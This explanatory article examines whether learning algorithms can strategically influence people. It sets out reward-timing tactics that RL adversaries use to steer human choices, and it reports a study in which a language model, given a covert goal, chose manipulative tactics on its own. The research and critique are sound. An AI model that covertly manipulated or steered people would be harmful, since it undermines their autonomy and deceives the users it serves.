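# Can learning algorithms strategically influence people? Mechanisms, experiments and measurement

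## What it means for an algorithm to influence people strategically

A learning algorithm is a program whose behaviour comes from data or feedback rather than hand-written rules. Such programs decide when a phone sends a notification, which posts appear first in a social feed, the order of search results and what a chatbot replies. Any of these decisions can change what a person does next. Researchers who study strategic influence ask whether an algorithm can choose its actions to cause such changes, and how strong the experimental evidence for this is.

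Writing on this subject often conflates three claims: that an algorithm affects people, that its makers or its training optimised it to do so, and that it adapts to the individual. Evidence for one claim does not establish the other two. For example, a billboard affects people, and its makers chose it for that purpose, but everyone who drives past sees the same billboard.

### The loop between algorithm and person

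The algorithm uses information about a person to choose what to show, rank, reward or say. The person's response then changes the information available for the next action, joins the data for the next round of training, or does both.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes a working example from LinkedIn. Non-urgent notifications, such as a colleague's work anniversary, wait in a queue, and every few hours the system either sends the user the top item or holds it back. In reinforcement learning terms, the *state* is the information available when the system decides, such as the number on the app's badge, the time of the user's last visit and the count of recent notifications. The *action* is to send or not to send. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, in this case whether the user visits the site before the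 next decision. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. At LinkedIn the quantity to maximise was the total

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, sets how much later visits count. LinkedIn's earlier system looked only one step ahead. It estimated the probability of a visit with and without a notification and sent one whenever the relative gain passed a threshold, which engineers tuned in live tests. With the threshold at zero it would have sent a notification for any gain at all, and the engineers expected that to annoy people into visiting less. The new policy learned, for each state, an estimate of the total future reward that would follow from sending and from waiting, and took the higher.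 Holding a notification back on Tuesday can then be the better move because of what the user is likely to do on Thursday.

The engineers trained this policy on one week of records from a small share of users, including some random decisions so that the records covered both actions. In a week-long live comparison with the old system, sessions rose by 0.30% while notifications fell by 3.49%, and LinkedIn then deployed the policy fully. The gain is small, and because the old system was also optimised, the comparison doesn't show how much notifications affect people's behaviour compared with sending none. *Horizon* (2018), which describes Facebook's reinforcement-learning platform, reports a push-notification policy that also compares the long-term value of sending a notification with that of dropping it.

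The same methods can serve a goal that the person shares. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. When a participant arrives at a grocery shop or restaurant, the algorithm decides whether to send a reminder, and the reward is whether the participant opens the app within 30 minutes. Opening the app is a proxy for choosing low-salt food, which the phone cannot record. But a participant who has learned to choose low-salt food may stop opening the app, and the algorithm may then send fewer reminders than the researchers would like. There can be other reasons for not responding. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that repeated messages can cause habituation and that a missing response may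 mean the person has disengaged.

These systems differ in two ways that matter for what follows. The first is their horizon. The salt algorithm counts only the reward from the current decision, whereas LinkedIn's counts a stretch of future visits. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that longer horizons give more room for manipulation, since no recommender can addict a user in a single step but a capable one might over many. The second is when they learn and when they only react to new inputs. The salt algorithm relearns its rule two and four months after each participant joins. Between those dates the rule stays fixed, although its inputs change with every shopping trip.

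An algorithm can aim to change behaviour without succeeding. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an analysis of HeartSteps, a trial of phone suggestions to walk more, in which the reward was the logarithm of steps over the following half hour. The estimated long-run average reward was 3.155 for a policy of sending suggestions only at home or at work, and 2.962 for sending none. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.016 to 0.402, so the data are consistent with no effect.

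### Influence, persuasion, manipulation

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen defines influence as a system leading someone to act, believe or feel differently than they otherwise would have. The definition is broad, but experimenters who use it have to estimate what the person would have done without the system, which in practice requires a comparison group.

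Researchers use "persuasion" in two ways. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), uses it for any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour. The study divides this into rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them, and manipulation, which bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses. Carroll and colleagues instead treat persuasion and manipulation as separate categories. The broad usage suits experiments better, because a change of opinion between two questionnaires does not show whether argument or trickery produced it. Three related terms cause less confusion: coercion removes options, nudging changes how a choice is presented, and deception causes false beliefs.

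Strategic influence can take any of these forms. It is influence by a policy that training or planning selected for its effect on a person's later behaviour. Because the definition depends on how the policy was selected, it covers both fair and unfair means. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more. The algorithm has to change what pupils believe to be useful, but few people would call it manipulative.

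### Whether manipulation requires intent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantively revised 2026) groups most accounts of manipulation by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Some accounts also require an intention to lead the other person astray. Marcia Baron thinks this requirement is too strong, and that aiming to get one's way while being reckless about the means is enough. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, whose extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her look like a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this.

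The encyclopedia's harder case replaces Joan, who has a mind, with an algorithm that tries out content, layouts and notifications and keeps whichever raise some target behaviour, such as purchases or votes for a candidate. It could end up with elements that everyone would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. One answer is that manipulation requires no intent. Another is that it does, so the algorithm does not manipulate. According to the encyclopedia, many readers will probably dislike both answers. Others say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or blame a designer who took too little care. Michael Klenk argues that manipulation consists of disregarding whether the influence gives the person any reason to comply.

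Klenk's view fits optimisers so easily that it may be too broad. If an algorithm scores layouts only by clicks, the score doesn't reflect whether people had good reasons to click. But the same is true of the salt app, whose reward counts only openings. If disregard for people's reasons is enough for manipulation, a great deal of benign software is manipulative. The natural way to avoid this conclusion is to consider how much care the designers took in choosing the reward, but then whether software manipulates again depends on a human state of mind.

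Carroll and colleagues do not settle the dispute. They split the concept into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, which researchers can look for separately.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. Causal influence diagrams define this precisely. Their nodes represent the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward, and their arrows run from cause to effect. The system has an incentive to control some feature X when a path leads from a decision through X to the reward. For LinkedIn's policy, such a path runs from a notification, through the user's later habits, to later visits. The diagram shows only that influence would raise the reward. A policy may never exploit the path if it has limited data or insufficient training, and designers can sometimes hide the path by optimising against a causal model in which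 the outputs have no effect on the user.

In this scheme, a system has intent if one can understand its behaviour as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. The system need not be conscious. This definition is meant to exclude accidents, since an algorithm that explores at random will occasionally do something covert, harmful and well rewarded without any tendency to repeat it. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect a person and see whether its behaviour changes in a way that maintains the influence. However, Carroll and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure intent, and the systems of most interest seldom have a model of the world that outsiders can inspect.

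Covertness is how unaware a person is of the way the system works on them. On this scheme, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. That seems too neat, because nagging and guilt trips happen in plain view and remove no options, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts them as manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the scheme to the Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative techniques", accepts covertness as a good proxy that sometimes backfires. It is also unclear what the person must be unaware of. A LinkedIn user, for example, sees the notification but probably doesn't know about the reward. In recent work on chatbots, the objective matters most. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

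Judging whether a recommender harmed someone requires a baseline, which is an assumption about what the person would have had without it. Carroll and colleagues list random recommendations, posts in date order, a competitor's product and no platform at all as possible baselines. The choice can determine whether the recommender counts as harmful. Akbulut and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting manipulation as a harm in itself, regardless of its consequences, while Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies only where significant harm results or is likely.

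Strategic influence requires only an incentive and behaviour that systematically follows it. An experimenter can test for this without deciding whether it counts as manipulation, which is one reason to distinguish the two terms.

### Where the strategy comes from

At LinkedIn and in the salt trial, designers wrote the desired behaviour into the reward. Anyone who can read the reward can see what the policy is for, but not how well it works.

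Training can also produce strategic influence that nobody asked for. If a feed's policy is rewarded for engagement, and posts that make people angry raise engagement, the policy may come to favour those posts. Researchers cannot detect this from the objective alone. They have to examine what the policy does and rule out simpler explanations, such as a large supply of posts that make people angry.

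A system can also plan its influence while it runs. Akbulut and colleagues gave a language model a covert goal in conversations with volunteers. In one condition they told it which manipulative tactics to use, and in another they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. In the second condition, the model itself chose any manipulative tactics it used during the conversation, with no training under way. A natural way to test for this kind of planning is to vary the goal and see whether the conversation changes. Planning and training can also combine, since a model may owe its skill at planning to earlier training on human approval.

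### From advertising to trained adversaries

Worries about manipulation are older than learning algorithms, and the debates over advertising and nudges concern tactics that humans devised. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". The philosopher Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone, and in 1997 Michael Phillips gathered evidence that critics vastly overestimate its power. A similar argument followed over nudges, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for subtle, non-coercive changes in how a choice is presented. Patients seem more willing to have an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, and philosophers still disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this manipulates them.

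Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an adversary, an algorithm rewarded for pushing a person towards a target behaviour. In the simplest of their three experiments, people chose the option the adversary favoured on 70% of trials, although both options carried the same number of rewards, which would suggest 50%. The researchers noted that the method could also be used for cooperative ends, and trained one adversary to make a division of money fair.

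The publicity was less measured. CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, quoted him in a news release as calling the implications "potentially quite staggering", although the same sentence described the research as theoretical. Donnellan (2021), in *AI can now learn to manipulate human behaviour*, reported that the AI had succeeded about 70% of the time, without the 50% needed to interpret that figure, though it noted that the situations were limited and unrealistic. By November, the magazine Discover had published Hurt (2021), *AI Is Learning to Manipulate Us, and We Don’t Know Exactly How*. An expert in the engineering magazine Create Digital objected that AI could not manipulate anyone unless an engineer developed the algorithm. That is true of the 2020 experiments, but it is less reassuring when engineers build a feed's algorithm without foreseeing the tactic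 it will use.

### Four questions to put to any study

**Was the policy learned?** An opt-out form for organ donation greatly increases registrations, but a person designed it. The increase is therefore evidence that people can be influenced, but not that an algorithm can learn how to influence them.

**Did the algorithm adapt to the individual?** A closed-loop algorithm responds to what the person does, while an open-loop one follows a preset course whatever the person does. Algorithms can also adapt to different degrees. LinkedIn's policy applies the same rule to each user's own state, while the salt algorithm fits some parameters separately for each participant.

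The stakes in the 2020 choice task were low, since a win earned only a smiley face on a screen. People may guard their savings or their vote more carefully, but the task can't show whether they do. Ethics limits how far experiments can raise the stakes, because researchers may not seriously harm people to find out whether an algorithm could.

The 70% figure covers only choices made during the task, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted. LinkedIn's engineers could observe the real behaviour of millions of users, but they still trained and tested within a one-week frame, citing the cost of measuring anything longer.

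## Modelling how a person chooses

### Why training needs a stand-in

LinkedIn could train its notification policy on a week of records because people were already using the site. A laboratory that trains an algorithm by trial and error has to generate the trials itself, and using people would be too slow and expensive. Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary for a bandit task, in which a person repeatedly chooses between options and sees only the reward of the one chosen. They trained each version for up to 900,000 iterations. To find the best of 18 combinations of training settings, they ran each through 2,000 simulated sessions at nine points in its training. This took 324,000 sessions of 100 choices each, compared with 157 people in the final test. At the 40 cents they paid each participant, using people for the selection step alone would have cost about $130,000 before bonuses.

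The adversary was trained against a learner model, a program that predicts a person's next choice from what has happened so far. The model could be fitted to existing data, since 484 people had already played the bandit task for other researchers with no adversary involved. One learner model can also be used to train several adversaries. In an investment game, the same model was used to train both an adversary that maximised its own earnings and one that aimed for an equal split.

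The drawback is that the adversary finds only the model's weaknesses. It won't discover human habits that the model fails to reproduce, and it may base its whole strategy on a quirk of the model that people don't share.

### Q-learning

Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning method that also serves as a popular model of how people learn from rewards. It keeps one number, Q, for each option, which stands for the reward the person expects from it. After each choice, the number for the chosen option moves part of the way towards the reward received:

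Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward, 1 for a win and 0 for nothing, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The number for the other option stays where it was. The softmax rule then turns the two numbers into a probability:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_left − Q_right)))

The parameter β is the choice sensitivity. When β is zero, the person picks at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably they pick the option with the higher value.

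Suppose α is 0.3, β is 5 and both values start at zero, so left and right are equally likely. The person chooses left and wins. Q_left rises to 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3, and the chance of choosing left again rises to 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%. If the next left choice wins nothing, Q_left falls to 0.21 and the chance falls to about 74%. If the person chooses right instead and wins nothing, neither value changes, because Q_right was already zero. A reward on an option the person doesn't choose also changes neither value, so an adversary can place rewards there without affecting the model.

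Researchers often add terms to this basic version. *Role of the hippocampal CA1 region in incremental value learning*, a study of choices by mice, tried variants with a preference for one side, separate learning rates for wins and losses, and a tendency to repeat the last choice. It may also be wrong to make the update proportional to the gap between the reward and the expectation, as Q-learning does. *Data driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* describes a search that produced a nonlinear rule, which predicted choices more accurately than traditional models in eight of nine published datasets.

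### The recurrent-network learner model

The learner model used by Dezfouli and colleagues is a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers, its internal state, from one trial to the next. On each trial the network combines its old state with the person's previous action, the reward that followed and whatever is now on the screen to produce a new state. A softmax layer then converts the new state into a probability for each available action. The way the state changes is learned from data rather than set by a rule chosen in advance, so the network can in principle pick up habits that nobody thought to write into an equation.

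The fitting minimises the loss

L(Θ) = −Σ_n Σ_t log π_t^n(a_t^n)

where Θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters and π_t^n(a_t^n) is the probability that the model gave to the action person n actually took on trial t. The loss is low when the model gave high probabilities to what people went on to do. In the Q-learning example, a model that put 82% on the left would incur a loss of 0.20 if the person went left and 1.70 if they went right. A model that always said 50% would incur 0.69 either way. Confident mistakes are therefore expensive.

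The researchers considered tiny networks of 3, 5, 8 and 10 units and chose among them by ten-fold cross-validation, which means fitting the network on nine tenths of the data, checking its predictions on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every tenth has been used for checking. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, in *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, list the winning sizes as 10 units for people in the bandit task, 8 for a task of pressing or withholding a key, and 3 for the investment game. Ten was the largest size they tried, so a bigger network might have predicted the bandit data better. Even so, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that networks of just one to four units often predicted the choices of individual animals and humans better than classical cognitive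 models did, across six reward-learning tasks.

The adversary also uses the network's internal state to adapt to each person. As with LinkedIn's policy, the same rule applies to everyone and only the state differs. During a live session, the network takes in the real person's choices instead of making its own, and updates its state accordingly. The adversary uses that state as a summary of the person's history.

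Dezfouli and colleagues don't report how often the learner model correctly predicted a person's next choice. They did test the approach on 1,000 simulated Q-learners, and an adversary trained on the network's imitation of them steered the real Q-learners almost as well as it steered the imitation. This supports the method, but Q-learners are much simpler than people. For the key-pressing task, the researchers fitted the model only to participants who made fewer than 32 errors in 350 trials, so it represents fairly careful people.

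### CATIE and the search for patterns

CATIE, a psychological model, is instead built from habits its designers believed people to have. The name stands for contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration. For the contingent average, CATIE finds earlier moments that followed the same recent sequence of outcomes and compares the rewards the options gave then, whereas Q-learning combines all past rewards from an option into a single number. Trend means following a recent rise or fall in rewards, inertia means repeating the last choice, and exploration means trying an option regardless of its record, which is more likely after a surprise.

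This machinery is needed to explain a pattern that simple learning models cannot produce. In Q-learning, a win makes an option more attractive at once, and the effect then fades. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017) reports that after a rare win on a risky option, people are relatively likely to choose it again on the next trial and least likely to on the one after. They then become more likely to choose it for about 15 trials, before the likelihood falls again. The paper attributes its findings to three tendencies: people search for patterns, surprises prompt them to change their choice, and a bad outcome keeps them away from an option, so they never find out whether it has improved (the "hot stove effect"). A model with these features captured the results of a 2010 prediction tournament better than the leading alternatives.

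A recurrent network could learn the same wave if its data contained enough rare wins, whereas CATIE has the tendency built in. This should help CATIE in unfamiliar situations if its psychological assumptions are right, but it cannot learn habits that its designers left out, even with more data.

A strategy designed to influence one model of choice may have little effect on another. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, computed sequences of rewards meant to draw a decision-maker towards one option, and a sequence designed for CATIE barely moved a simulated Q-learner. They then launched a competition, open to designers using either quantitative models or rules of thumb, and tested the entries on real people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe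 the winning entry, which they wrote by hand on the hunch that people like regularity for its own sake. It used no fitted model of the person. They conclude that models of choice based solely on reward may be incomplete. That seems right, although a contest between submitted entries cannot show how well the best possible model would have done.

### Centaur and language models as simulated people

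These models are all limited in scope. A network fitted to choices between two squares on a screen cannot represent an investment game, let alone a conversation. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to build one model for any experiment that can be described in words. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain text, covering 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open-source language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. Only the participants' responses counted towards the loss, so the model learned to predict what people did and not how experimenters phrase instructions.

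The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. For this group, the average loss per response, the same log-likelihood measure as before, was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. These losses correspond to Centaur giving the response a person actually made a probability of about 64% (a geometric average), against 57% for the specialised models. Centaur did better in all but one experiment. Much of what people did remains unpredicted, though some of it may be noise that no model could predict.

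Centaur's main attraction as a stand-in is that it also works on tasks that were not in its training data. That data included no bandit task with exactly three options, yet Centaur's loss on one was 0.42. A specialised model scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 that comes from giving each option an equal chance. The researchers deliberately excluded logic problems from training. On a set of these, Centaur's loss was lower than Llama's (1.65 against 1.92), but a loss of 1.65 corresponds to a probability of only about 19% for the answers people gave.

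Predicting one choice from a person's real history is easier than simulating a whole session, because in a simulation the model's own choices become its history and small errors can accumulate. An adversary trains on simulated sessions, so simulation matters more. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur's simulations in three kinds of task. In a two-option bandit task, Centaur earned about as much as people and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In a task that distinguishes people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was rewarded, its simulated participants included both types and mixtures of the two. This variety is useful because an adversary trained only against an average person would be poorly prepared for anybody unusual.

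Centaur's makers also present it as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges that the model predicts behaviour remarkably well but raises theoretical concerns about treating this as a sign that it shares the mechanisms of human cognition. Someone who only wants to steer people can rely on predictions without a theory as long as conditions stay close to those in the data. Once an adversary changes the conditions, a model that predicted well without sharing those mechanisms may become inaccurate.

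Of the models described here, the recurrent network has the most direct evidence from real people, since adversaries trained on it shifted volunteers' behaviour in three different tasks. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on prediction and simulation, not on steering. Centaur would also take far more compute than a ten-unit network to train an adversary that needs hundreds of thousands of simulated sessions.

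### When the adversary leaves the data behind

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their learner models to data from people playing without an adversary. An adversary is designed to create situations that push people towards a target, and these situations may be rare or absent in ordinary play. The model still assigns a probability to every action in them, but with little or no data to support it. Reinforcement learning researchers call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error.

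The investment game shows how few of the possible situations a dataset can cover. A person invests money over ten rounds, and the other player returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the proceeds each round, so almost 9.8 million sequences of repayments are possible. The researchers had data from 232 people, who had all faced repayments chosen at random. A selfish adversary might well want to try several generous rounds followed by one in which it keeps everything, but random play rarely produces such a sequence. The model therefore has to extrapolate people's reactions from their responses to other sequences.

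The search for a good adversary can make the problem worse. The researchers kept whichever version scored highest against the learner model, and a version can score highly by exploiting the model's mistakes as well as people's real habits. Their bandit adversary's target share (the percentage of choices that went to the favoured option) was 76.4% against the model and 70% against people. They suggested that the people in the test may have differed from those in the training data. Extrapolation error would produce the same kind of gap, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. If extrapolation error contributed, an adversary trained on a better model could have steered people further.

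Dezfouli and colleagues kept the networks small partly to limit extrapolation error. They also proposed a more direct remedy for designing experiments, in which researchers test the trained adversary on people, add their responses to the data, refit the learner model and repeat the cycle until people behave as intended. An app that relearns from its own users, as the salt-reduction app does, collects this kind of data in normal use. Dezfouli and colleagues conjectured that the cycle would often converge, but their experiments stopped after one round.

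## Training an algorithm to steer a person's choices

### The training step

After fitting the learner model, Dezfouli and colleagues froze its parameters and trained the adversary against it.

In the bandit task, each participant chose 100 times between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. After each choice, the participant saw a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. The researchers fixed one square in advance as the target. Before each choice, the adversary assigned a reward to both squares, to neither, to the target only, or to the other square only. It could not change the rewards once the participant had chosen.

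It also had a budget. Over the session it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square. Without that rule the best strategy would be obvious, namely to pay for every target choice and for nothing else. With it, the problem was to maximise

E[ Σ_t 1(a_t = target) ]  subject to  Σ_t r_t(target) = Σ_t r_t(other) = 25

Here a_t is the choice on trial t, 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and r_t is 1 if the option carries a reward on that trial. The adversary scored a point each time the learner model chose the target. To enforce the budget, the software blocked further rewards on an option after its 25th, and once an option had as many rewards left as there were trials remaining, it placed one on every remaining trial. An adversary that held back the non-target option's rewards would therefore have to assign them in a block at the end, when anyone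 who chose that option would win every time.

The training method was deep Q-learning. It belongs to the same family as the Q-learning model of human choice, but a neural network does the estimating, and the estimate covers all the reward still to come. For each move m in a situation s, training pushes the network's estimate towards

Q(s, m) = R + max Q(s′, m′)

where R is the point scored now, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the four moves available there. (This version omits the usual discount factor.) The situation consisted of the learner model's internal state, its current probability of choosing each square, the trial number and the count of rewards already placed on each side. Most of the time the adversary made the move with the highest estimate. On a small share of trials, 10% in the version that did best against the human model, it moved at random, so that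 training also covered moves that had looked poor at first.

Only the second term of the equation matters in this task. A person finds out about a reward only after choosing, so the reward can affect choices on later trials but not on the trial where the adversary places it. An adversary that counted only the current trial, as the salt-reduction app does with its reminders, would value all four moves equally.

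Dezfouli and colleagues could have trained the adversary directly on the records of human play, without a learner model, which is called batch reinforcement learning. They point out that a learner model makes the result easier to interpret, because researchers can run the trained adversary against the model and observe how the adversary behaves.

The live test had 157 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The adversary adapted to each person through the learner model's internal state, but neither program's parameters changed during the test, so the adversary was not trained on these participants.

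### Where to put the rewards

The Q-learner from the earlier example, which chose left with a probability of 82% after one win there, shows why timing matters. Suppose left is the target. The adversary still has to place 25 rewards on the right, and this is a good time to place one because the simulated person has only an 18% chance of finding it, compared with 50% on the first trial. If the person does find it, Q_right rises to 0.3, level with Q_left, and the probability of choosing left drops back to 50%.

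If the adversary puts a reward on the left on the same trial, a second win there is likely. That win would raise Q_left to 0.51 and the probability of choosing left to 93%, so an unwanted reward placed on the right on the following trial would be even less likely to be collected.

The adversary cannot keep this up, because rewards on the target are limited too. Each unrewarded left choice lowers Q_left by 30%, and three in a row would take the probability of choosing left from 82% to 74%, 68% and 63%. But an occasional reward is enough to stop the decline. If every fourth left choice were rewarded and right choices never were, the probability of choosing left would settle into a cycle between 66% and 88%. Having 25 rewards over 100 trials allows roughly that rate. If all 25 rewards on the right were placed on trials immediately after a rewarded left choice, when the chance of choosing right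 is 12%, the person would find about three of them. This example is simplified, since each reward found on the right would disrupt the cycle, but it shows how equal numbers of rewards can produce unequal choices.

The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained against simulated Q-learners behaved much like this. During the first half of the session, it placed a few rewards on the target and none on the other square, which kept the probability of a target choice at around 70 to 80%. Towards the end, it used up the other square's rewards whenever the learner was more likely to choose the target, and placed target rewards more densely to offset any of those the learner found. On average, the learners chose the target 73.4% of the time.

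Against the model of human players, the adversary started with an unbroken run of rewards on the target. Once the model was choosing the target steadily, the adversary began to use up the other square's rewards. It also placed rewards on the target less often, which saved them for later and had little effect on the model's choices. When the model switched to the other square, the adversary brought it back with a short burst of target rewards.

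One simulated player tended to alternate. After an unrewarded choice of the other square, it usually returned to the target on the next trial, and the adversary placed an unwanted reward on that trial. The adversary cannot exploit the plain Q-learner this way while Q_right is zero, because an unrewarded choice of the right square leaves its values unchanged.

A count of the rewards afterwards would show 25 on each side, because only their timing favours the target. The researchers inferred the algorithm's tactics from simulated sessions. These tactics plausibly explain the results with people too, but the researchers did not test each tactic separately on people.

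### Swapping the adversaries

Dezfouli and colleagues tested how far such tactics carry over by swapping the two adversaries. The adversary trained on the model of human players achieved a target share of 55.2% against a model of Q-learners, compared with 73.8% for the adversary trained on Q-learners. The adversary trained on Q-learners achieved 58.1% against the model of human players, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on that model.

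This matches Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, in which a network trained on the CATIE model moved a Q-learner only to 52%, while a network trained on the Q-learner itself moved it to 70%.

Both tests used only simulated choosers, so they don't show how real people would respond to an adversary trained on the wrong model. They do suggest that an adversary's success depends on how accurately it models the chooser. Much of its advantage seems to come from exploiting that chooser's particular habits, and less from general tricks such as giving rewards early. A company with detailed records of its customers' choices could therefore steer them more effectively than a competitor that had the same training software but no such records.

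### What to compare the 70% with

People chose the target option 70% of the time, and a statistical test ruled out chance as the reason this differed from 50%. But 50% is a nominal baseline, since no control group played the task under other conditions.

If rewards fall at random and the target is equally often on the left and on the right, people should by symmetry choose it 50% of the time on average, and only a very odd group would choose it 70% of the time. It is therefore hard to doubt that the adversary had an effect. But the experiment did not include a second group playing against a fixed sequence, with the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end. Such a sequence needs no training, and in Dan and Loewenstein's simulations it led a Q-learner to choose the target 55% of the time. Without that group, the experiment cannot show how many of the 20 points came from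 the training, or from the adversary's ability to react to each person.

The learner model was trained on the choices of 484 people who played without an adversary. Those choices could have provided at least a rough baseline, but Dezfouli and colleagues report no target share for them.

The low stakes are one reason to be careful with the figure. Another is that people start such a task with no preference between the two squares. The adversary created one, and people had little reason to resist because the squares were equally good overall.

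### Raising errors by reordering

The second experiment used a go/no-go task, in which people have to press the space bar when they see one stimulus, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they see another, such as a blue triangle. Of the 350 trials, 90% are go trials, so that pressing becomes a habit and the 35 or so no-go trials catch people out. (One sentence in the paper gives the 90% to the no-go trials, which contradicts the rest of the description and would defeat the purpose of the task.)

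This adversary could change only the order of the stimuli, and its objective was to maximize the number of mistakes of either kind. It was also open-loop, since its only inputs were the trial number and the number of stimuli of each type already shown. It picked each stimulus with a certain probability, so the sequence could differ between people, but only by chance.

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to 770 people who had seen the stimuli in random order, then tested the adversary on 139 others. The average number of errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7. The adversary had moved no-go trials towards the end of the session, where people in the earlier data made more mistakes on them. The researchers suggest that it did not move all of them there because a dense cluster of no-go trials would make people more alert, so the best sequence has to balance fatigue against alertness.

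An increase of 2.2 errors is about 23% in relative terms but well under 1% of the trials. The researchers acknowledge that this may look modest but argue that the task is so bare that any significant change is an achievement. That is a reasonable comment on the method, since the adversary had almost no means of influencing people's choices, but it doesn't make the effect any larger.

This experiment improved on the bandit test by including a comparison group, although apparently not a randomised one. The random-order figure seems to come from the people recruited earlier to fit the model, and the researchers collected the adversary's data later, so some of the difference could reflect who happened to sign up each time.

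The cut-off of 32 errors, which removed roughly the worst quarter of the random-order group from the learner model's data, also applied to people who faced the adversary. Because the adversary was trained to cause errors, it may have pushed some people over the limit and out of the average, in which case the true effect is larger than 2.2. The result also leaves out careless people, who might have been easier or harder to push into making errors.

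Despite its limits, this experiment separates selecting for an effect on people from adapting to each person, which the bandit experiment combines. Training selected the sequence for its effect on people, and the sequence worked to some extent without adapting to the individual. In that respect it resembles the billboard, except that an algorithm found the design.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

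The 2020 team took the bandit task from the Choice Engineering Competition, Dan and Loewenstein's contest between quantitative models and rules of thumb, announced in 2019. The announcement gives the everyday example of someone who organises a seminar with a different guest each week, knows which speakers are interesting, and has to decide how to spread them over the year to keep attendance up.

The competition used the rules already described and had two tracks. A static entry was a complete sequence of rewards, fixed beforehand and the same for every participant. A dynamic entry was a program that set the rewards for each trial based on the participant's earlier choices and payoffs. There are about 6 × 10^46 possible static sequences, too many to find the best one by trying them all, so a designer needs either a model of how people choose or a good hunch.

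A total of 3,521 people took part, again through Mechanical Turk, and each played against a single entry. (Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also give a figure of 3,259, which is 3,521 minus the 262 who played against their own dynamic entries.) The organisers used a procedure called successive rejects, which sends more participants to the best-performing entries. This was itself a simple way of learning to influence people, although humans wrote the entries it chose among.

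#### Two winners

Two papers published in 2025 report results that seem at first to contradict each other. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a press release about the organisers' paper, the most effective schedule was based on the psychological model CATIE and significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. The release presents this as evidence that mathematical models beat psychological intuition. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, however, report that their entry, which they designed from intuition, outperformed every other algorithm in the competition.

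The explanation is that the rules treated the two tracks as separate competitions. The CATIE-based schedule came first among the static entries. The hand-designed rule, RaCaS ("regularity as carrot and stick"), came first among the dynamic entries and had a higher target share than the best static entry. The press release does not mention the dynamic track.

Even within the static track, intuition lost less clearly than the release suggests. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by the rule's designers, reports that their best static sequence, also based on intuition, reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner. Both claims can be true if the release compares the CATIE schedule with the intuitive entries as a group. Models may well beat the average intuitive schedule without reliably beating the best one. That would still be useful to a company or government, which cannot know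 in advance whether its own intuition is good.

#### How RaCaS works

RaCaS rewards target choices at regular intervals. It rewards every second target choice in the first 11 trials, then every third, every fourth and, from trial 41, every fifth, before shortening the interval again over the last 40 trials. If the person tries the other option, the pattern stops and resumes only when they have returned to the target. After ten target choices without a reward, RaCaS falls back to an easier pattern. It places rewards on the other option only on trials where the target also carries a reward, or at the end of the session, when it must use up the remaining rewards.

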